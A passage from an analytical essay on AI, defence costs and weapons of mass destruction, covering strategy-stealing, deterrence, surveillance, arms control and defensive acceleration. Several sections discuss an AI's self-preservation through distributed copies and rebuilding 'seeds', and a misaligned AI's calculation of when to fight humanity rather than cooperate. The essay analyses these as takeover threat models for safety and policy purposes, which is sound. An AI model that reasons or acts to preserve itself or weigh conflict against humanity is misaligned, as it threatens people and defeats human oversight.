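The weakness of this reply is that it covers only the leader's share of resources, not the total. Suppose the leader has 90 units of resources and a rival has 10. The rival uses a weapon that destroys 60 of the leader's units, and the leader copies the attack and destroys everything the rival has. The leader's share has risen from 90 to 100 per cent, but the total has fallen from 100 units to 30. An AI that cared only about its share would count this as a success, though it would be a catastrophe for anyone who cared about the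 people who died.

A rival that cares little about destruction can also demand concessions by threatening to destroy everything. The leader can make the same threat, but it will not frighten a rival that has less to lose.

A leader may also be unwilling or forbidden to use some strategies it could copy. An AI that works for people has owners who can be sued or prosecuted. As otto.barten and Martin point out, a hostile AI could break into servers, steal money and manipulate people, while a defensive AI would have to stay within the law. If the defensive AI worked as a police force, it could act only after a crime and only on its own territory. As part of an army, it could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war. They add that a lawful defender may have more money, more staff, better cooperation from the authorities and more public trust. They don't settle which side gains more overall,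 but conclude that humanity could be in danger even if developers learned to build AI that reliably did what its owners intended.

Protecting people is also expensive. In a talk about competition after AGI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that good values may lose out over the long run to "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. A small difference in growth rates would be enough for this to happen. If people who spend part of their income on living well start with 99 per cent of all resources and grow by 4 per cent a year, a rival that reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent catches up in about 480 years. That leaves time to respond, but the first group would lose the lead it needs for defence long before the two were equal.

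Critics of the assumption add that an AI deferring to its owners will carry out some of their bad decisions, and may be unable to use a strategy that they can't understand well enough to approve. Some owners may also hand their resources to an AI that does not share their aims.

### Does defence need the same abilities as attack?

According to the offence-defence symmetry thesis, an AI that protects humanity indefinitely against hostile AI needs broadly all the abilities of the systems it defends against. Security services, for example, have to understand how terrorists work, and computer security specialists need much of the same knowledge as hackers. If the thesis is right, a weak, safe AI cannot guard against a strong, dangerous one.

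The symmetry thesis and the strategy-stealing assumption complement each other fairly well. The symmetry thesis implies that a defender with fewer abilities than the attacker would fail, and the strategy-stealing assumption implies that a defender with equal abilities and more resources should succeed, because it can copy whatever the attacker does.

But a defender might know everything about missiles that its opponent knows and still be unable to pay for thousands of satellites. So even if the symmetry thesis is true, it does not support the premise that defence costs k times as much as attack.

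There are good reasons to doubt the thesis in its full form. The developers of seL4, the core of a computer operating system, used mathematical proof to rule out large classes of flaws, which is very different work from finding a flaw and breaking in. Similarly, engineers can make a respirator without knowing how to make a virus. Such defences are attractive to a leader that worries about its own AI, because the leader could build them with systems of little use to an attacker.

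### Finding threats first

A leader may also learn of new dangers before its rivals do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models what happens as better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train an AI to a given standard. More people can afford abilities that only the richest developers had before, and the richest developers can afford abilities that nobody had. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and spread afterwards.

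The length of the head start depends on how fast costs fall. Training GPT-3, a language model, cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be two years behind, and one with a hundredth would be four.

The leader could use those years to prepare. In computer security, it could use its best model to look for flaws, then repair them before weaker models were able to find them. Four years would be plenty to develop a vaccine if the 100-day target proved realistic, but too short for a ten-year programme of cleaning indoor air. The leader would have to start such slow defences before it knew exactly which threats were coming.

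A head start in AI also lets the leading country be more careful. Shulman told Patel that a country a year or two ahead could put off dangerous steps, such as building robot armies that might turn on it. When rivals are close behind, the leader is more likely to take the risk.

Pilz and colleagues discuss several ways the head start could disappear. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run it at once, as can a spy who steals them. Developers may also fail to notice a dangerous ability until the model is in wide use, so attackers could find it first. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large budget. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did in the same year, so a small group could be the first to build some specialised tools.

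The lead may also shrink on tasks where AI performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving them. If AI for designing pathogens approached a similar limit, rivals would eventually match the leader's ability to design them. The leader could still run many more copies of its model, which would help with searching and monitoring.

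Even a clearly better AI may not be enough to defend against biological threats. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They conclude that governments should watch for abilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare to restrict their spread. A head start is therefore much more useful against threats that the leader can fix once it knows about them than against those where it gains only an earlier warning.

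### What an AI would have to protect

Everything so far applies whether a leader is protecting itself or people, but the four premises are much harder to justify when an AI only wants to survive.

Pathogens cannot infect a powerful AI, and spare copies protect it against many other threats. If it has copies at 20 sites, and each site independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives. With 50 sites, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

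AI may also care less than people do about individual survival. Shulman pointed out to Patel that developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so the goals that last through training probably do not include keeping any particular copy running. An AI with such goals could accept losing most of its copies, as long as a few survived and had the means to rebuild.

The difficulty is that a running AI today depends on power stations, cooling, replacement chips and the people who look after them. Shulman notes that giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify, and that people could physically destroy them. If a pandemic killed the workers who make chips, the AI would lose computing capacity as its hardware failed. If a tenth of the surviving chips failed each year, half would be gone in less than seven years.

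He imagines an AI overcoming this with "seeds", remote facilities that hold enough equipment to rebuild industry from scratch. With existing technology, a seed would have to be very large, because making advanced chips takes a supply chain that runs through many countries. Nobody knows how small a seed could eventually become with AI's help. Until a seed exists, a threat to people also threatens the AI, which gives it a selfish reason to protect them.

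Copies also share weaknesses. If every copy runs the same software, one flaw might let an attacker disable them all, and the figure of 88 per cent, which assumes that copies fail independently, would no longer hold. A cyberattack may be the closest thing an AI faces to a contagious disease. The AI could reduce the danger by varying its software from site to site, which would make it somewhat less efficient, or by keeping some copies disconnected from any network.

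People have no such options, and a hostile AI that could manage without human workers would have little to fear from a pathogen it used against them. A friendly AI that had to protect people from such an opponent would face the full cost disadvantage of defence. It could protect itself much more easily, but might still be unable to save anyone else.

### When an AI might prefer to cooperate

The argument ends with the leader disarming its rivals, but a leader that cannot be sure of keeping pace may not be sure of winning a fight either. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined an AI's choice of whether to fight humanity. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Shulman replied that these reasons are less threatening when the AI might plausibly defeat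 humanity but cannot be confident of doing so. A lower chance of success also makes conflict less attractive to the AI relative to cooperation.

To illustrate his point, suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat 0 and cooperation 60. The AI then gains by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If people offer it a better deal that makes cooperation worth 90, its chance must be above 90 per cent.

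The keep-pace argument can weaken some of this. If cooperation means living with armed rivals at a 1 per cent risk of ruin each year, the AI's deal has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the AI cares only about reaching the end of that century, a deal otherwise worth 90 is worth about 33, and fighting becomes attractive when the chance of victory is above one in three. If the risk halves every decade, the same deal is worth about 74. Better defences for everyone would therefore make the AI less inclined to attack, even if they never made it completely safe.

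Shulman suggested two ways to make cooperation more attractive if developers cannot build reliably safe AI. Developers could build systems that would be satisfied with few resources, and people could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI would gain by fighting and what it would gain by cooperating. A more recent post, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, makes a similar proposal for present-day developers. If an AI turns out to want something unintended but easy to provide, such as a high score on its tasks, refusing it may needlessly make a cooperative relationship hostile. The post proposes granting such wishes only while the AI is not caught behaving dangerously, and only if doing so does not make it much less useful or risk giving it larger ambitions.

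Both proposals require an AI to trust that people will keep their promises after it has given up the chance to fight. People must also trust that the AI's wishes are as modest as they look, because neither proposal would work on an AI that always wanted more.

A power with several rivals has a further reason for restraint. Shulman compares disunited AI systems to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights a neighbour may be killed, and even if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors. Suppose three powers have 100 units each, and one spends 40 units disarming another. It then has 60 units against the third power's 100. A leader with 1,000 times the resources of all its rivals combined could easily absorb such a loss, but at a cost-exchange ratio of 100 it would also have enough to keep defending itself.

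## Prevention, deterrence and early defence as alternatives to keeping pace

A leader that cannot outspend its rivals on defence has options other than attacking them first. It can try to keep dangerous weapons out of reach, threaten retaliation, build defences before a threat arrives or negotiate limits. Any of these may cost far less than blocking every attack, but each depends on conditions that may not hold, such as the weapon requiring a scarce material that can be guarded or the enemy fearing retaliation.

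### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but they could not have explained the ban without giving away the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it anyway. They might have confiscated glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Bostrom expects many cities would have been destroyed even if governments had responded with constant surveillance and summary executions. He thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to produce.

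Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world governs itself very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The danger arises because states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law in secret, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would also destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

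He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people. If the police had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each of them, about eight would still succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 5 per cent, the chance of missing each person could be no more than about one in 156,000.

Making people less hostile would help only a little. Suppose there are 8,000 attackers, and devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one to all of them succeeding, with the threshold equally likely to fall within each doubling of that range. There are about 13 doublings between 1 and 8,000, and halving the number of attackers removes only the last, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent. By similar reasoning, Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

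### The price of watching everyone

If the ingredients of a weapon are everywhere and some of its users do not fear punishment, Bostrom thinks the only general protection is to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings and alerts officials. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, nearly as much as CBO expects an American missile shield to cost over 20 years.

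The system would also make mistakes. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even that number assumes the system wrongly accuses only one person in 10,000.

Enforcement on this scale concentrates power. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hostile to the idea. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and points out that the World Health Organization failed for years to acknowledge that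 Covid-19 spreads through the air. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from any safety rules, although he thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

The objection is more serious if a powerful AI does the enforcing. An AI able to stop every state and individual from arming could also stop them from correcting it, so people would have to be sure of its aims before giving it the job.

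In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has seen no data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and he warns that reasoning from extreme cases tends to produce bad policy. His request for data is fair, but a steady record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, as Tabarrok's figures on war deaths showed. Hanson's warning about policy is harder to answer, because universal surveillance would burden society every year, even if nobody invented the weapon it was meant to stop.

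### Scarce materials and spreading knowledge

Prevention is much cheaper when a weapon needs something rare. Suppose 1,000 sites worldwide handle material that could go into a bomb, and guarding and inspecting each one costs $1 million a year. The total is $1 billion a year, about a thousandth of the cost of watching everyone. Both numbers are assumptions, but even if both were ten times higher, guarding the sites would still be far cheaper. Inspectors could also measure the material at each site, and a theft would show up as a shortage.

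Copying knowledge leaves no such trace, because the owner still has it. Censorship also cannot stop another scientist from making the same discovery independently. Biological weapons lie in between, since they require knowledge and skill but also equipment and supplies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so individuals would not need their own machines to make it. He also suggests background checks for people who work in some laboratories. Such checks would matter most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, while only specialists could use it.

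Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes similar controls for AI that could help terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their models' weights (parameters) from theft, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. Controlling chips looks promising as a counterpart to controlling uranium, because chips are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones.

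Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the resemblance does not last, because a given level of AI ability gets cheaper every year, as happened with GPT-3. A terrorist needs only enough ability for one kind of attack, however capable the best models become. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Because soil naturally contains a little uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

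Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train at first, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. After six years it would cost $100,000. A government that began by watching a few large companies would then have to watch small businesses and wealthy hobbyists as well. Toner concludes that permanent control would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. She still sees a use for export controls on chips, which can limit the number of developers able to build the most advanced models, and for measures that delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a year or two.

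### Nuclear deterrence when one side has better AI

Deterrence works without control over what a rival knows or builds. Fearon argues in his essay for Perry World House that AI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability only by enabling one side to destroy all the other's weapons first or by providing a nearly perfect defence. He considers both unlikely, even for AI much more capable than people.

Suppose the attacker has to destroy 200 weapons on submarines, trucks and aircraft. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, it has a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. Nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, so Fearon doubts that even a superb AI could estimate these probabilities reliably. The defender can also lower the attacker's chances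 by adding decoys or by moving its weapons at random, because an AI cannot foresee a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. This is how North Korea can deter countries with much larger economies. It also makes forcibly disarming a nuclear power a poor option for a leader in AI, because even enormous wealth would not make it safe to attack a country that had hidden its nuclear weapons well. But such a crisis is dangerous when both sides care intensely about the outcome, as the United States and China might over Taiwan.

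Others are less sure that nuclear deterrence will survive. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat it as an open question whether AI will undermine deterrence, but say that if it did, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries. Fearon himself accepts that better AI could weaken states' current forces and lead to an expensive and risky effort to restore them.

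Karl Mueller, in another Perry World House essay, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers expect it to do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to escape retaliation might attack while it still could. Fearon's technical argument cannot rule out such an attack, though it would make one less likely if the governments concerned believed it.

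### Attackers who do not fear retaliation

Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about states. He considers it obvious that if AI let anyone create and release a deadly contagious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. A state has to consider retaliation and the danger of infecting its own population, while an individual may care about neither.

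The difference follows from what a threat has to achieve. It deters a rational attacker if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, L is what the attacker would then lose, and G is what it gains from the attack. If G is 10 and L is 100, the threat works only when p is above 10 per cent. For a missile launched from a state's territory, p is close to 100 per cent. For an outbreak that might be natural, it could be very low. The FBI took about seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001. For an attacker who wants to die, L may be zero, in which case even certain identification is not enough.

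A defence can also deter attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, but Mueller points out that this works only if the attempt itself is costly. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to an attacker and the defence reduces the chance of success to 1 per cent. The attempt is still worth 10 on average, so an attacker who can make it for less than 10 has reason to keep trying.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

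Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose a form of deterrence for AI projects. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that AI powers already face this threat.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the idea down into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

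- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field of strategic importance.
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent, and each of the other two about 60 per cent if the claims before it are true. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 per cent that all three are true. The estimates are personal judgements. Giving every claim 80 per cent would raise the result to 51 per cent, and giving every claim 50 per cent would lower it to 12.5 per cent.

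Fearon's analysis counts against the first claim, because a China whose nuclear weapons still protected it would have less reason to panic about American AI. The second is doubtful partly because AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A leader could add computing power in steps, each too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that uncertainty about where the limit lies can itself deter, and that a rival could start with minor sabotage to show what it will not accept. But either side might misjudge the other, and strikes on American soil could lead to nuclear war.

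The two proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* also call for different levels of security. Delaney reasons that anyone who wants the threat of sabotage to work should avoid the highest standard of cybersecurity, so that rivals can observe a project and disrupt it without bombs. But developers need strong security to keep their models' weights away from terrorists. Security that stops a terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence might satisfy both aims, though a foreign service that can enter a data centre to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it.

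Even successful sabotage would only slow the development of AI. Rivals would keep whatever nuclear, biological or chemical weapons they already had.

### Building defences before the threat arrives

Bostrom recommends slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection comes first or at least soon after. Buterin proposes a similar policy, defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than the dangerous ones they counter. He adds the condition that the protective technologies should not give more power to a central authority.

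To illustrate the policy, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and people carry testers that can detect a new virus after a software update. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester finds the virus and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. The arithmetic is plausible. If filtered air had reduced transmission to two new infections per case, and 60 per cent of people then infected nobody, the average would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would shrink. It is less plausible that so many people would own the equipment, since someone would have to pay for it years before it was needed.

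The criticism that Buterin finds most compelling comes from people who work on AI safety. They say half a century might be long enough to build such defences, but AGI could be three years away and superintelligence could follow three years later. His first answer is to make people who use, supply or develop AI legally liable for harm it causes. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks during an attack, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

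If that were not enough, he would support a way of pausing AI worldwide. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless three international bodies all approved their use each week. By withholding approval, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would give them a good deal of power under a plan meant to avoid central control. However, they would have to approve every chip or none, so they could not favour one company or country.

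Toner offers a more modest way to gain time. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when the most advanced models first gain an ability and when widely available models have it too. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Many preparations need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and teaching power grid operators about new kinds of cyberattack.

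Suppose a dangerous ability appears in 2027 and becomes widely available in 2029, while the necessary defence takes three years to build. If work starts when the ability appears, the defence will be a year late. Toner recommends both forecasting such abilities and delaying the open release of models that have them, and either measure would allow the defence to be ready on time if it gave defenders an extra year.

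The buffer can also vanish. A new technique might make models that anyone can already download much better at hacking, without warning to defenders. Several threats might arrive together, or operators might take too long to change their practices. Toner does not think her approach would help much against AI systems that escape human control. Bostrom points out that no head start solves the problem if destruction remains easier than protection once both technologies have matured.

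### Giving defenders the strongest models first

AI companies can use the buffer by giving defenders better access to a new model than everyone else. Toner suggests encouraging the use of the best models to build defensive tools, so that widely used security software gains each new ability before attackers can get it. She expects the strongest model to be able to defend against weaker ones only in some cases, though some people think it always could. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme applies the idea of favouring defenders to biology.

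Early access costs little compared with most defences, but it helps only if defenders act on what they find. Suppose developers use their head start to repair 80 per cent of the flaws that a model can discover, but only 32 per cent of businesses, the share with a two-week update policy in the British survey, install the repairs promptly. An attacker who later gets a similar model could still use about 74 per cent of the flaws on average. Automatic updates would help the remaining businesses more than a better model for defenders would.

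The company also has to decide who counts as a defender. A government agency that protects its own country's networks may break into other countries' networks, and a small hospital may never hear of the programme. If an attacker steals a defender's password, any looser restrictions given to the defender will help the attacker.

### When a defence alarms a rival

A defence built against one opponent can make another feel less secure. This was the concern behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia has already announced an underwater drone in response to American defences. Fearon expects that a nearly perfect shield would push rivals even harder towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons, so the defender would still be vulnerable after paying for the shield.

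Biological defences can cause similar alarm. A country that has vaccinated only its own people against a pathogen could release it with less fear of the consequences, just as the walls in the earlier example make a biological attack more attractive to the country behind them. Its neighbours cannot easily tell whether it vaccinated people as a precaution or to prepare for an attack.

Sharing a defence reduces this problem. If the neighbours get the same vaccine, the first country gains no advantage from releasing the pathogen. Vaccines whose designs anyone can copy, which Buterin prefers, therefore have a strategic benefit as well as a medical one. Repairing widely used software protects rivals too, because they run the same programs. Missile defence is much harder to share, because a rival that knew exactly how the interceptors worked would know how to evade them.

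### What rivals gain by agreeing not to arm

Two rivals that match each other's military spending can both gain by agreeing to spend less. If each spends $100 billion a year on weapons and neither gets ahead, an agreement to spend $20 billion each saves each of them $80 billion a year and leaves the balance unchanged. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion over the Cold War while greatly reducing the danger. Yet the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

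Each side's willingness to disarm depends heavily on whether it can catch the other cheating. Suppose a state gains 100 units of benefit by secretly breaking an agreement if nobody notices, but loses 60 if inspectors find out and the agreement collapses. Cheating is then worthwhile on average unless the chance of detection is above 62.5 per cent. If a more powerful weapon raises the gain to 1,000, the chance must be above 94 per cent. The most dangerous weapons therefore need the strictest inspections, which states are also most reluctant to allow.

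AI is especially difficult to inspect. In an essay for Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military AI are often identical and a thorough inspection would expose a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to be recognisable, for instance by running on distinct hardware. Fearon adds that the United States and China share an interest in keeping AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, much as the Cold War superpowers both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But biology has far more peaceful uses than bomb-making materials do, and banned biological work is harder to spot.

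Miles Brundage, another contributor, is more hopeful about verifying limits on the most advanced AI. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare a country's total computing power with records of how it was used. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and can account for 97 per cent of their work. The remaining 3 per cent equals the work of 3,000 chips, which is too little for a forbidden project that needs 10,000. Once better methods cut the requirement to 1,000 chips, the country would have to account for more than 99 per cent. Verification, like controls on terrorists' access to AI, gets harder as the technology becomes cheaper.

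Brundage wants penalties that escalate from losing access to new chips, to sanctions, to the threat of force in extreme cases. He distinguishes this from a surprise attack on a rival's AI project because the rules would be clear in advance. Delaney also considers verification decisive, since states that cannot check on each other have a reason to break an agreement first. He recommends research on verification regardless of one's view of threats to sabotage data centres.

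American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. If each government feared sabotage, regular talks could keep one from mistaking an accident for an attack. But talks alone do not limit what either country may build.

Governments can sign agreements on behalf of their citizens, but a cult will not sign one, and a state that has promised not to make biological weapons may be unable to stop a group on its territory from trying. The best response therefore depends on the attacker as well as the weapon. The table gives a judgement for each pairing and includes cyberattacks and AI projects, which are not WMD, for comparison.

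| Weapon or threat | Adversary | Most suitable response | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles | Nuclear-armed state | Deterrence, with verified limits on weapons | A leader believes that a first strike would succeed, or fears one |
| Nuclear bomb | Private group | Guarding fissile material | Theft, or a much easier way to produce the material |
| Contagious pathogen | State | Agreement and deterrence, with shared defences | Inspectors miss a secret programme, or nobody can trace the outbreak |
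| Contagious pathogen | Small group or individual | Broad defences built early, with checks on key supplies | The attack comes before the defences are ready |
| Chemical weapon | Private group | Controls on materials, police work and medical preparation | Police miss the warning signs, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo |
| Cyberattack | Criminals or state | Early access for defenders and prompt repairs | Organisations do not install the repairs |
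| Bid for dominance through AI | Rival state | Verified limits on the largest projects | Hidden computing power, or sabotage that leads to war |
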